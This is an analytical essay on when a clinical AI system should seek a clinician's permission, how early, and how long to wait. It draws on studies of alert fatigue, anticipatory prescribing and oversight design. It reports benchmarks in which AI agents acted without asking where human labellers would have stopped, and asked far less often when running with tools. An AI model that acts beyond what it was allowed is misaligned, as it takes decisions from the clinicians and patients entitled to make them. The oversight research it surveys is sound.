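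An unusual-patient trigger is meant to catch some of those confident mistakes by checking whether the patient resembles the people in the system's training data. Designers can also set it to flag types of cases that the system is known to handle badly. Jia and colleagues mention a prostate cancer tool that performed poorly on particular variants of the disease, and a hospital could send such cases to a pathologist. But the trigger can flag patients whose differences don't affect the decision and miss ordinary patients who need an exception. Heart failure is common among people with sepsis, so the trigger might well miss the patient in the running example.

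Having the system ask before it does anything hard to undo makes sense for giving fluid, which nobody can remove quickly, but works badly for omissions. At any given minute, withholding fluid looks reversible because the system can still give it later, but giving it later can't undo an hour of poor blood flow.

A conflict with the patient's stated wishes needs different handling, because a doctor usually can't authorise going against them. If a competent adult has refused a transfusion, someone has to talk to the patient, even if a doctor approves the request. This trigger also depends on an up-to-date record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant described opening a chart for a specific purpose and giving low priority to a prompt about the patient's resuscitation status. A record that shows no objection is therefore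 weak evidence that the patient has none.

### The CURE-AI rule

Zikos and colleagues have a separate rule for protocol conflicts. When the system's plan differs from an active protocol, the system estimates a risk. If the risk is above a locally set threshold, the system stops automated decision-making and escalates the conflict to a clinical supervisor. Otherwise it suppresses its own plan.

It is unclear which risk they mean. Their prose says the system flags a conflict when following the *protocol* might endanger the patient, but their formula compares the risk of the *system's plan* with the threshold. This may be a slip in notation, but the two versions can give very different results. Here are four invented patients, with their chances of serious harm and a threshold of 10%.

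| Patient | Risk under the protocol | Risk under the system's plan | Result by the formula | Result by the prose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 5% | Suppress | Escalate |
| B | 5% | 20% | Escalate | Suppress |
| C | 41% | 40% | Escalate | Escalate |
| D | 9% | 1% | Suppress | Suppress |

The formula does not send patient A's case to the supervisor, though A has the most to gain from the departure, but it does send patient B's, whose plan is four times as dangerous as the protocol. The prose version gets both of these right, but it escalates patient C, who would gain one percentage point, and not patient D, who would gain eight. A designer could instead compare the two risks and escalate when the plan lowers the risk by at least five points. Only A and D would then qualify. This requires a decent estimate of both risks, which is missing for the sepsis patient.

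Whichever risk the system uses, it will never raise some useful departures with a clinician. If the sepsis patient's estimated risk falls just under the threshold, the infusion runs to 2.4 litres and the doctor never learns that the system would have recommended half that amount.

Suppression is often right. In the scenario Zikos and colleagues use, the system calculates a standard insulin dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the hospital's renal protocol catches the mistake. But the rule can discard a good plan as easily as a bad one, and their proposed test of the framework wouldn't reveal this. They say they would have to revise the framework's premise if clinicians using it did not order fewer inappropriate tests or violate protocols less often, but a system that suppressed every departure would do very well on protocol violations.

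Zikos and colleagues present the framework as a blueprint and report no empirical validation. They leave the thresholds to each hospital, but suggest a stricter limit for their risk-and-uncertainty rule when the user is a resident rather than an attending specialist. That seems sensible, but where residents cover the wards at night, it would produce more requests when fewer doctors are there to answer them.

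### Do AI models know when to ask?

A capable model might weigh all these considerations itself. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how well models judge when to ask, using 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

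None of the scenarios is medical, but the distinction between asking for permission and asking for facts would be useful on a ward. If the system asks "May I give half the usual fluid?", someone with authority has to answer. Anyone who can look it up can tell the system which of two heart scans is the later one, and a nurse may do so sooner.

Three computer science students labelled every scenario, and their majority label served as the reference. The benchmark includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios, each designed to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or who will see the result. In one pair, the agent moves a file to the Trash in one scenario and deletes it permanently in the other. Ten models judged each scenario five times.

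Agreement with the students ranged from 50.6% for GPT-OSS-20B to 73.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while each student agreed with the other two on 74% to 80% of scenarios. The models acted in 20.2% to 58.8% of the cases where the students would have stopped, and stopped in 19.4% to 29.0% of the cases where the students would have acted. The first error is more worrying, and nine of the ten models made it more often than the second.

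The agreement scores make some models look better than they are. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule that agreed with the students more often than eight of the models did. The rule's decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the top scorer, did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that varied the stakes. A clinical system could likewise ask about a reasonable share of cases while ignoring how badly each one could go.

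All ten models also asked less often when they had to carry out the task with tools than when they only judged what to do. In 48 of the scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of its runs with tools. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unknown, but a hospital that tested a trigger on written cases could badly overestimate how often the system would ask on the ward.

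The three models that Pochampally tested with explicit written rules scored between 97.3% and 100% on cases where a policy settled whether to act or ask. This is a reason to write down the triggers for a request, and to check them with ordinary code where possible, rather than rely on a model's sense of when to ask. Written triggers don't help with cases their writers failed to foresee, and many departures come from such cases.

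The wording of a request matters too. A plain "yes" led a model to act in 117 of 120 cases when it had asked a simple permission question, but only a third of the time when it had asked about timing. A request that a doctor can settle with one word is less likely to need a second exchange.

These results depend on the judgement of three students, and newer models may behave differently. The students' majority label was "request a fact" in only eight scenarios and "refuse" in one, so the benchmark provides little evidence about those two choices.

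### Rules that only say "ask"

Explicit rules help only if they decide actual cases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and seven of them, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

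One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the ten actions that a model had escalated. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group with a model's help. Only the difference from the group that decided everything remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the overreaching actions that were not blocked went ahead because the rule-writers approved them when asked. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything.

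Those approval rates aren't directly comparable, because the rule-writers saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask". But fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the rule-writers saw fewer prompts on average, about 11 compared with 18 in the first group. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but we can't tell from Yan's data.

Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise, and the same applies to hospital committees. A committee that marks every awkward case "ask a doctor" moves the decision from a meeting, where several specialists could discuss it, to one doctor at 3 a.m. Some of those cases could instead become standing orders, and others outright prohibitions. Yan also suggests letting reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels, so that silence counts as approval. The study took about eleven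 minutes per person and had no real stakes, so its percentages probably wouldn't carry over to clinicians.

### What asking too often costs

Hospitals already have decades of experience with software that interrupts doctors. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Both rates are above the range of 44% to 97% found in a systematic review that the paper cites.

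An override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision rather than a mistake, according to the narrative review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*. In Alabama, 70% of the alerts concerned a drug the patient had received before, and the prescribed drug exactly matched the recorded allergen in only 9.7%. Most of the overrides may have been reasonable. The danger is that the few important alerts look like the others. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold risk of adverse drug events.

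In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw was not associated with acceptance. If clinicians simply grew used to reminders, acceptance of six newly launched ones should have fallen over time, but it did not. The study is observational, and clinicians with more complicated patients may receive more reminders and have better reasons to decline them. Still, the findings are a reason to avoid sending several requests about one patient when one would do.

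Approval prompts have an equivalent problem, which is that people say yes by habit. The clearest measurements come from programming. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approved 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company's research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so repetition made testers less likely to block the command, but most failed to block it even early on. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had much less to lose than a doctor would.

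In principle, a system that asks more often could be less safe, because reviewers become habituated to requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When the system escalated everything, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. It shows that the safest escalation rate could be below 100%, but nobody has fitted a fatigue curve like this to real clinicians.

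There is less evidence that requests harm *other* patients by interrupting their doctors. Interruptions are frequent. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* cites an average of 9.7 an hour for emergency physicians, and *Workflow interruption and nurses’ mental workload in electronic health record tasks* recorded 14 an hour while nurses worked on electronic records. But the first paper's three experiments found no effect on diagnosis. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, reviewed 19 studies and found that distraction was linked with workload and reduced awareness of the situation. Only one of the 19 examined task errors directly, and the review could not establish that distraction harms patients.

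### How low-value requests delay an urgent one

The delay to other requests doesn't depend on fatigue at all. Suppose one doctor answers requests in the order they arrive and spends three minutes on each on average, about as long as the physician calls in the Massachusetts ambulance study. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary in the way the simplest queueing model assumes, the average answer time is

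answer time = s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average handling time and ρ is the share of the doctor's time that requests take up.

| Requests per hour | Share of the doctor's time | Average answer time | Chance of waiting over 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 20% | 3.75 minutes | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 8% |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 37% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 61% |

If the system adds twelve non-urgent requests an hour to four urgent ones, the average answer time for the urgent ones quadruples. The chance of an answer taking more than 15 minutes rises from one in 50 to more than one in three. Doctors also have patients to see, so in practice the delays would start to climb with far fewer requests.

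How much one more request adds to the average answer time therefore depends on how busy the doctor already is. Going from four requests an hour to five adds 15 seconds, while going from 16 to 17 adds five minutes. This is a reason to raise the threshold for a request as the load rises. Turan lists a similar policy as future work, one that escalates according to the expected benefit of a review and the reviewer's remaining attention. The uncomfortable consequence is that the same patient might get a doctor's opinion on a quiet night but not on a busy one.

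Ranking the requests recovers most of the lost time. At 16 requests an hour, if the doctor finishes the current request and then always takes an urgent one next, urgent requests get answers in 6 minutes on average instead of 15. But an urgent request that the system has wrongly ranked as routine takes 18 minutes, longer than with no ranking.

People respond very differently to hospital software alerts depending on how the alerts are labelled. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions that set off mandatory-level alerts, 54.2% at the warning level and 1.0% at the reminder level. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the labels can't explain the whole difference. Only about 3% of the alerts were mandatory, and people might comply less often if half of them were. A request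 sent as a reminder is barely different from one the system suppresses. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, reports that tiered alerts have been shown to be feasible only in single-site studies.

Batching means holding requests back and sending them together. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue* wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. Batching suits decisions where waiting does little harm, such as a dose limit for ordinary hypertension. It would be a poor choice for the sepsis patient, because hourly batches would use up an average of 30 minutes of the 75-minute lead time before anyone could see the request.

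Combining everything about one patient into one request may also make reviewers read it more carefully. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of single permission prompts. People reject plans over taste as well as safety, so the gap overstates the difference in how carefully they read. Even so, one request covering the volume, the rate and the time of the next check would probably get more thought than three separate ones.

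### Errors that nobody records

Most of this evidence favours asking less, but overrides are easier to count than suppressed plans. Each override is logged, so Masud and colleagues could count 100,418 of them. A plan that the system suppresses is not recorded unless the designer arranges for it, and if the patient then does badly, the notes will show only that the staff followed the protocol. Pochampally could measure how often models wrongly failed to ask only because the students had labelled the cases in which the models went ahead without asking.

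The balance also depends on how heavily the designer weighs a missed request. Turan penalized letting a catastrophic action through 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Before allowing for fatigue, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything.

A hospital could get some of the missing evidence by logging every suppressed plan and having a clinician review a random sample afterwards. The sample would have to be large to show that serious mistakes are rare. If the clinician reviews 300 suppressed plans and finds no serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). At that rate, a system that suppresses 10,000 plans a year would make about 100 serious mistakes a year.

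Among the requests that do go out, the hospital could plant some that a careful doctor should refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output, because each one the overseer misses is direct evidence of degraded judgement. The software would have to ensure that approving a planted request had no effect on the patient. Each planted request would also take the doctor about three minutes while real requests waited.

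## How early should the request go out?

Once a departure is worth asking about, the system has to decide when to ask. A designer can use simple arithmetic to estimate the last safe moment to ask, but it is harder to say whether the system should wait until then or send the request as soon as it detects the need.

### Counting back from the last useful moment

The calculation starts at the moment when the departure stops being fully useful and subtracts the time that each earlier step needs:

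latest safe moment = U − R − D − A

U is the last useful moment. R is long enough for the system to reach someone in a high percentage of cases, D is the time that person needs to read the case and decide, and A is the time it takes to carry out the decision.

For the patient with sepsis and heart failure, U is minute 90, when 1.2 litres have gone in at the standard rate. Suppose the system reaches a doctor within 30 minutes in 95% of cases, the doctor takes 15 minutes to decide, and a nurse needs 10 minutes to change the infusion. These numbers are invented, and the last is twice the earlier allowance because the nurse may be with another patient. The answer has to arrive by minute 80 and the lead time is 45 minutes, so the latest safe moment to send the request is minute 35 (90 − 30 − 15 − 10).

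The system found the heart failure at minute 10, which leaves it 25 minutes to spare. If the fluid ran twice as fast, U would be minute 45 and the latest safe moment to ask would fall ten minutes before the infusion started, so the system couldn't ask in time however quickly it noticed the problem.

The latest safe moment to send the request depends heavily on which percentile of acknowledgement time the designer uses for R. At the Nantong hospital the median is 35 seconds, which puts that moment at about minute 64, but half of all requests sent then would be acknowledged too late. The 95th percentile puts it at roughly minute 50. The 99th percentile is about an hour, which puts it at minute 5, before the system has found the heart failure. Choosing a percentile therefore means deciding how often a late answer is acceptable. With 200 such patients a year, the 95th percentile allows about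 ten late answers and the 99th about two.

The formula also treats D and A as fixed, although they vary. If the designer uses typical values for them, more than 5% of answers will take effect too late. Adding three separate 95th percentiles would send the request earlier than necessary, because the three steps will seldom all be slow for the same patient. A better method is to time the whole sequence, from sending the request to the change in the infusion, and use the 95th percentile of the total.

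### The same patient at night

The table shows how the answer could change on a night shift. All the figures are invented, and a hospital would need to replace them with its own.

| | Day | Ordinary night | Night, with the doctor in theatre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching someone, 95% of cases | 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Reading and deciding | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
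| Carrying out the decision | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Latest safe moment | Minute 35 | Minute 10 | 20 minutes before the infusion starts |

On the ordinary night, the system has to ask as soon as it finds the heart failure. It could ask ten minutes earlier if it searched the record before starting the fluid. If the doctor is in theatre, even asking then would be too late, and a hospital that wants a timely answer would need to have a second doctor available or get permission earlier in the day.

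The slowest cases at night may be those in which someone lost the request. Bowers, Gwyn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from end-of-life injectable medication patient safety incidents in the community*, analysed 419 safety reports from England and Wales. In one, care home staff rang at 2.30 a.m. about a dying resident in pain. They rang again at 4.30 and learned that nobody had logged the first call. The nurse, held up by another visit, arrived at 7. Staff choose which incidents to report, so the reports can't show how common such delays are. But a hospital that measures R only from correctly logged requests will miss this kind of delay.

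### What the clock leaves out

The formula treats the chance to help the patient as a period of time. Liu and Liu use a broader concept, the recovery margin, which is the room left to correct the patient's course. They divide it into at least three reserves.

Biological reserve is whether the patient's body and the treatment's time limits still allow an effective correction. For the sepsis patient, it depends on how much more fluid the heart can handle and how long the organs can tolerate poor blood flow. Operational reserve is whether monitoring, human review and rescue can happen in the time available. Epistemic reserve is whether there is enough reliable information to recognise that something needs correcting and choose a response. An old heart scan or a blood pressure cuff that has slipped off reduces it.

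Liu and Liu argue that a surplus in one reserve should not offset a safety-critical shortage in another, because a correction needs all of them. Suppose the patient is stable and a doctor is free, but the heart scan in the record belongs to someone else with the same surname. The doctor could answer within a minute and still be wrong. If a designer scored the reserves out of ten as 9, 9 and 1, the average of 6.3 would look adequate. Liu and Liu therefore want staff to see each reserve separately, and warn against assuming that the reserves combine into a single number.

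They also treat a missing measurement as uncertainty, never as a sign that the patient has reserve left. When the cuff slips off, the system loses epistemic reserve even if the patient is doing well. It may then need to ask a nurse to refit the cuff before asking a doctor for permission.

The formula covers the first two reserves reasonably well, because U reflects the patient's biology and R, D and A reflect the hospital's operations. It has no term for bad information. A designer could account for it by subtracting the time needed to repeat a doubtful test. If a bedside heart scan took 20 minutes and the doctor wouldn't decide without it, the latest safe moment on the day shift would move from minute 35 to minute 15.

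Operational reserve also differs between hospitals. A patient in a small rural hospital may need an earlier request than an identical patient in a large one, because help takes longer to arrive. Liu and Liu worry that reducing a system's authority wherever rescue is slow could deprive poorly served patients of useful care. They would prefer hospitals to improve rescue arrangements where they can.

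### The reauthorisation boundary

Liu and Liu use the recovery margin to decide when a system should lose some of its authority. Their recoverability boundary is the point at which there is effectively no acceptable way left to make a particular correction. The reauthorisation boundary comes earlier, when the margin has shrunk or conditions have changed so much that letting the system continue without fresh human judgement is no longer justified. Crossing this earlier boundary would automatically suspend or narrow the relevant permissions, because an alert alone might leave the system free to continue.

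They say this earlier boundary should leave enough time to detect the problem, notify someone, reconstruct the case, make a judgement and intervene. Apart from detection, these are nearly the same steps as in the counting-back formula. In the day-shift example, the recoverability boundary for keeping the total to 1.2 litres is minute 90, and the reauthorisation boundary can be no later than minute 35. If a separate monitor checks the patient only every ten minutes, it could notice a crossing up to ten minutes late, so the reauthorisation boundary should move to minute 25.

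The "material change" condition could require an even earlier request. Discovering severe heart failure at minute 10 may well count as a material change, and the system would then have to ask at once, even if the arithmetic showed it could wait.

Liu and Liu want rules outside the agent's planning process to check whether a threshold has been crossed, so that the agent can't justify waiting longer. Each health system and its responsible clinicians would set the conditions. Nobody has validated any thresholds, and Liu and Liu describe theirs as "proposed design elements, not validated clinical rules". They suggest starting with patients on warfarin, an anticlotting drug whose effects clinics already monitor closely.

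Liu and Liu expect low recovery-margin indicators to predict failures to escalate and difficult takeovers better than the usual measures of severity and task performance do. If a large enough study found that they didn't, Liu and Liu say the framework or its measurements would need rethinking. They accept that the scheme could produce too many escalations and make clinicians approve requests out of habit.

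### Reasons not to ask at once

If a system with 25 spare minutes sends its request immediately, the doctor has the most time to answer, but the system may not have enough evidence yet. At minute 10 the sepsis patient has had about 130 mL of fluid. By minute 35 the patient has had about 470 mL, and the system can report whether blood pressure has risen and whether breathing has worsened. A doctor who receives the earlier request may reasonably reply "ask me again in half an hour", and is then interrupted twice for one decision.

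The request may also become unnecessary. The system may find a newer scan showing that the heart has recovered, or a doctor on a ward round may change the fluid anyway. An early answer can go out of date. A "yes" at minute 15 is based on the patient's condition at minute 10, and if blood pressure collapses at minute 50, the smaller volume may be the wrong treatment even though a doctor approved it.

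Whether these reasons justify waiting depends on how much harm a late answer does compared with a needless request. Suppose that if the system waited from minute 10 to minute 35, it would find 40% of its requests unnecessary, but the chance of a late answer to the other 60% would rise from 2% to 5%. For every 1,000 requests it would have sent at minute 10, waiting would avoid 400 needless ones and cause 18 more late answers. Waiting is then worthwhile only if a late answer does less harm than about 22 needless requests, which would take more than an hour of a doctor's time at three minutes each.

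Waiting to send the request is clearly better for a dose change in ordinary hypertension and clearly worse in cardiac arrest. The sepsis case is less clear because nobody knows how much harm the extra fluid from a late answer would do. The percentages in this example are invented, but a hospital could measure its own by recording when the system first considered each request and whether it was still needed later.

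### How quickly an answer loses its value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of answers experimentally, though in office and programming work. The researchers gave AI agents 84 tasks with part of the instructions missing. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the researchers supplied the missing part 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, measured against the usual length of a run with complete instructions. For comparison, they also ran the tasks with complete instructions and without ever supplying the missing part. The experiment used four models and over 6,000 runs.

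The paper concludes that clarifying the goal, such as what the user wanted produced, lost nearly all its value after 10% of the task, while clarifying an input, such as where to find the data, kept value until about 50%. The table gives the share of tasks that the agents solved at least once in three tries, for two of the three task sets.

| When the missing piece arrived | Goal, tool-use tasks | Input, tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
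| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| At 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| At 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| At 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| At 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| At 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

The value of clarifying goals fell steeply only in the tool-use tasks, which were short, at 6 to 20 actions. Even there, an answer about goals 30% of the way through still recovered a quarter of what the agents had lost. By the halfway mark in these tasks, clarifying inputs gave results only three percentage points better than no clarification. In code repair, late answers about either goals or inputs still helped considerably. The simulated office tasks, the third set, were so hard for the agents that timing made little visible difference. Each column is based on 18 to 28 combinations of task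 and model, so small differences mean little.

Gulati and colleagues also state that agents do worse with clarification after the midpoint than if they never ask. The input results for tool use fit that claim, but their code-repair figures contradict it.

Their explanation for the different rates of decay may be more useful than the percentages. They propose that

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

where V(t) is the value of an answer at time t and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. An answer loses value as the agent commits itself to work that the answer would have changed.

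Both plans give the sepsis patient the same first 1.2 litres. Approval that takes effect by minute 90 spares the patient the full 1.2 litres that would have followed. At minute 120 it spares 0.8 litres, at minute 150 it spares 0.4, and at minute 180 it spares none. (The plans also differ in how fast the fluid runs, so timing matters slightly before minute 90 too.) If the request were instead for a different antibiotic from the protocol's first choice, much of the value of approval would disappear when a nurse gave the first dose. A designer should therefore find the first step at which the two plans diverge in a way that is hard to correct, and make sure the request goes out well before it.

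None of these tasks were clinical, and clarification differs from permission because it doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do. The missing information also arrived instantly and was always correct, so the percentages describe when an answer has to arrive. A clinical system would have to ask earlier than that, by however long the answer takes. Because the experiment didn't penalize interruptions, it provides evidence about the harm of late answers but almost none about the harm of asking too soon.

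In a separate test of 300 sessions, the researchers let three models ask for information on their own, after warning them that some might be missing and telling them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, first asking 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at the halfway point on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently, but the results are a reason to set the latest safe moment for asking in ordinary code rather than leave it to the model.

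### Getting a conditional answer in advance

A doctor can also give approval in advance that applies only if the need arises. The best-documented example is anticipatory prescribing in palliative care. A GP or other prescriber orders injectable drugs for symptoms that a dying patient may develop, such as pain, agitation or breathlessness, and signs a chart authorising visiting nurses to give them. The drugs and the chart stay in the patient's home. This is in effect a standing order for one named patient. The nurse still has to assess the patient before giving the drugs but doesn't have to ring a doctor.

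Without that permission, someone must get a clinician to assess the patient, obtain a prescription and a signed chart, get the prescription to a pharmacist, collect the drugs, take them to the house, and find someone qualified to inject them (Bernstein, Polak and colleagues, 2026, *Accessing and Administering Anticipatory Medications for Community End‐of‐Life Symptom Control*). One participant in the paper's focus groups described being fourteenth in a GP surgery's telephone queue.

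Advance permission shortens only part of the wait. *Carer administration of as-needed subcutaneous medication for breakthrough symptoms in people dying* (Poolman, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 40 pairs of patients and family carers in Wales and Gloucestershire, in which half the carers were trained to give the injections and the others called a nurse as usual. The median time to a dose was 5 minutes with trained carers and 105 minutes with usual care. Most patients in the trial already had anticipatory prescriptions, so the usual-care patients were probably waiting mainly for a nurse. A sudden flare of pain typically lasts about 30 minutes, so a dose after 105 minutes would usually miss it.

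The comparison is weak because only three usual-care households returned diaries, recording 20 doses in total, while 11 households in the other group recorded 147 entries. Later figures from North Wales, where trained carers gave injections to 101 patients outside a trial, show a similarly short median of 10 minutes.

Permission in advance removes most of R and D from the formula but does not change A. A clinical system already connected to an infusion pump has a very small A, so it might gain more from advance permission than a community nurse who has to drive across a county.

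That speed requires doctors to answer some questions that never arise. *Anticipatory prescribing in community end-of-life care*, a systematic review (Bowers, Antunes and colleagues, 2023), found four studies in which between 37% and 64% of anticipatory prescriptions were used. If each decision takes three minutes, doctors would spend roughly five to eight minutes for every permission used at those rates. They would spend an hour if a hospital system sought permission for contingencies that came up only one time in twenty. Advance permission therefore suits likely departures better than unlikely ones. The review also found no robust evidence that anticipatory prescribing improves symptom control, although clinicians widely believe it does.

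### What goes wrong with permission given early

Nobody knows exactly when a patient will need anticipatory drugs. Bowers, Pollock and Barclay (2021), in *Unwelcome memento mori or best clinical practice?*, examined the records of 329 people in England who had died. Prescribers had issued the drugs to 167 of them, a median of 17 days before death, with a range of 0 to 1,212 days. For 17 patients, they issued the drugs alongside antibiotics because they couldn't tell whether the patient was dying or had a treatable infection. Some patients were deteriorating fast when they got the prescription but then recovered. *Mapping patient journeys* (2026) likewise attributes the wide range largely to the difficulty of predicting how someone will die, especially someone who is frail or has several illnesses.

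An old permission can mislead the next clinician. Bowers and colleagues point out that visiting staff who don't know the patient sometimes take the drugs in the house as a sign to focus on end-of-life comfort, even when the patient isn't dying yet. A clinical system could make the same mistake by treating a stored permission to give less fluid as evidence that the patient's heart is weak.

Permission can also be too broad. The inquiry into Gosport War Memorial Hospital in England found that at least 456 patients died after doctors prescribed opioids, often with the instruction "please make comfortable", and staff gave unjustified doses, commonly through syringe pumps, which infuse a drug continuously. Bowers and colleagues cite the case as a warning against advance orders that have wide dose ranges and let someone else decide when to start. *Policy for anticipatory prescribing of ‘Just in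 Case’ medication for symptom control* (Cornish and Smith-Bishton, 2025) cautions prescribers around Bristol that authorising a syringe pump in advance is not always appropriate, because it is hard to predict which drugs and doses the patient will need.

Sometimes permission given in advance turns out to be unusable. Of the safety reports that Bowers and colleagues analysed, 135 concerned drugs that staff had not started or given in time, often because a valid chart, equipment or supplies were missing. Participants in Bernstein and colleagues' focus groups complained of charts that need about nine signatures, where one omission can stop a nurse from treating the patient. Software that relies on advance permission should check that the permission is complete while the doctor giving it is still there to correct it.

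### When advance permission should expire

British palliative services have set very different time limits. Severn Hospice's *Patient Specific Direction Authority to Administer As Required Medicines (PRN)* (2024) is valid for three months, but after four weeks the nurse must discuss the doses with a prescriber before giving the first one. Cornish and Smith-Bishton require a review at six months, when the prescriber must rewrite or discontinue the chart. NHS North East London's *Policy for the use of a Pan-London Symptom Control Medication Authorisation* (2025) sets no fixed period, noting that the law doesn't either, and recommends reviewing the chart often enough for the individual patient. No trial has compared these limits.

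The London policy relies more on the patient's situation. Before giving a drug, the nurse has to consider whether the circumstances are still those the prescriber had in mind. If the patient isn't dying but has fallen and broken a hip, the chart is not valid, however recently someone signed it. More than three as-needed doses in 24 hours also prompt a review. Severn Hospice similarly tells nurses to seek advice if three doses in a day haven't worked.

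These tests catch different problems. A time limit forces a review even if nobody has noticed a change, while a test of the situation can end a permission on its first day. Repeated use suggests that the original plan isn't working. A clinical system could apply all of them, and could easily check the clock and count doses. It would have more trouble with the broken hip, because the prescriber would need to have described the intended situation in terms that software can check.

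The time limits would have to be far shorter for the sepsis patient. Suppose a doctor sees the patient before the infusion starts and gives the system permission to stop at 1.2 litres if a scan confirms severe heart failure. That permission could expire at the end of the third hour, when the protocol's infusion would have finished. It could end sooner if blood pressure fell below a stated level, if the diagnosis changed, or if the monitor stopped giving reliable readings. Liu and Liu similarly say that when a clinician restores an agent's authority, that authority should have a defined scope and duration.

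It is less clear whether the permission should also lapse when the doctor who gave it goes home. The night doctor may disagree with it or not know it exists. But if all permissions expired at the evening handover, the system would lose them just as doctors became harder to reach.

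## How long should the system wait for an answer?

If the system sends its request in good time and nobody replies, each extra minute of waiting gives the doctor another chance to answer but also adds to the harm of leaving the decision unmade. At some point the system should stop waiting and move to its fallback. The most useful method for choosing that point comes from designers of office software, who developed it after their own system had waited far too long for some answers and not long enough for others.

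### The transfer-of-control model

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) model a software agent that can hand a decision to a person and take it back later. They call a planned sequence of these steps a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, then decides itself. H alone means the agent asks and waits indefinitely, and A alone means it decides without asking.

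The model compares strategies using four inputs. Decision quality is the expected value of a decision by the human or the agent, given how likely each is to make a mistake and how much harm the mistake would do. The answer-time distribution gives the chance that the human will have replied by a given time. The wait cost, W(t), grows until the decision is made or a deadline passes, after which further delay does no more harm. The last input is the benefit and harm of any action that gives the human more time to answer. For instance, an agent that postpones a meeting by 15 minutes reduces the harm of waiting for its user's answer, but inconveniences everyone else who planned to attend.

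If an answer arrives at minute t, the result has a value equal to the quality of the decision minus W(t). The expected value of a strategy is the average of this value over all the times an answer might arrive, including the chance that none does. The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected value.

In the office, A let the agent do whatever it judged best. A clinical system usually has no authority to depart from its protocol alone, so if no one answers, it has to do something it is already allowed to do, such as guideline care. The model can help a designer decide when the system should stop waiting, but the system still can't treat the lack of an answer as permission to depart from the protocol.

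### When to stop waiting

At any moment, the system can compare what it expects to gain from one more minute with what that minute costs. Let h(t) be the chance per minute that an answer arrives, given that none has arrived so far (statisticians call this the hazard rate). An answer replaces the fallback with the clinician's decision, so the expected gain from waiting is h(t) multiplied by the difference in value between the two. The cost is W′(t), the rate at which the wait cost is rising. The system should keep waiting while

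h(t) × (value of the clinician's decision − value of the fallback) > W′(t)

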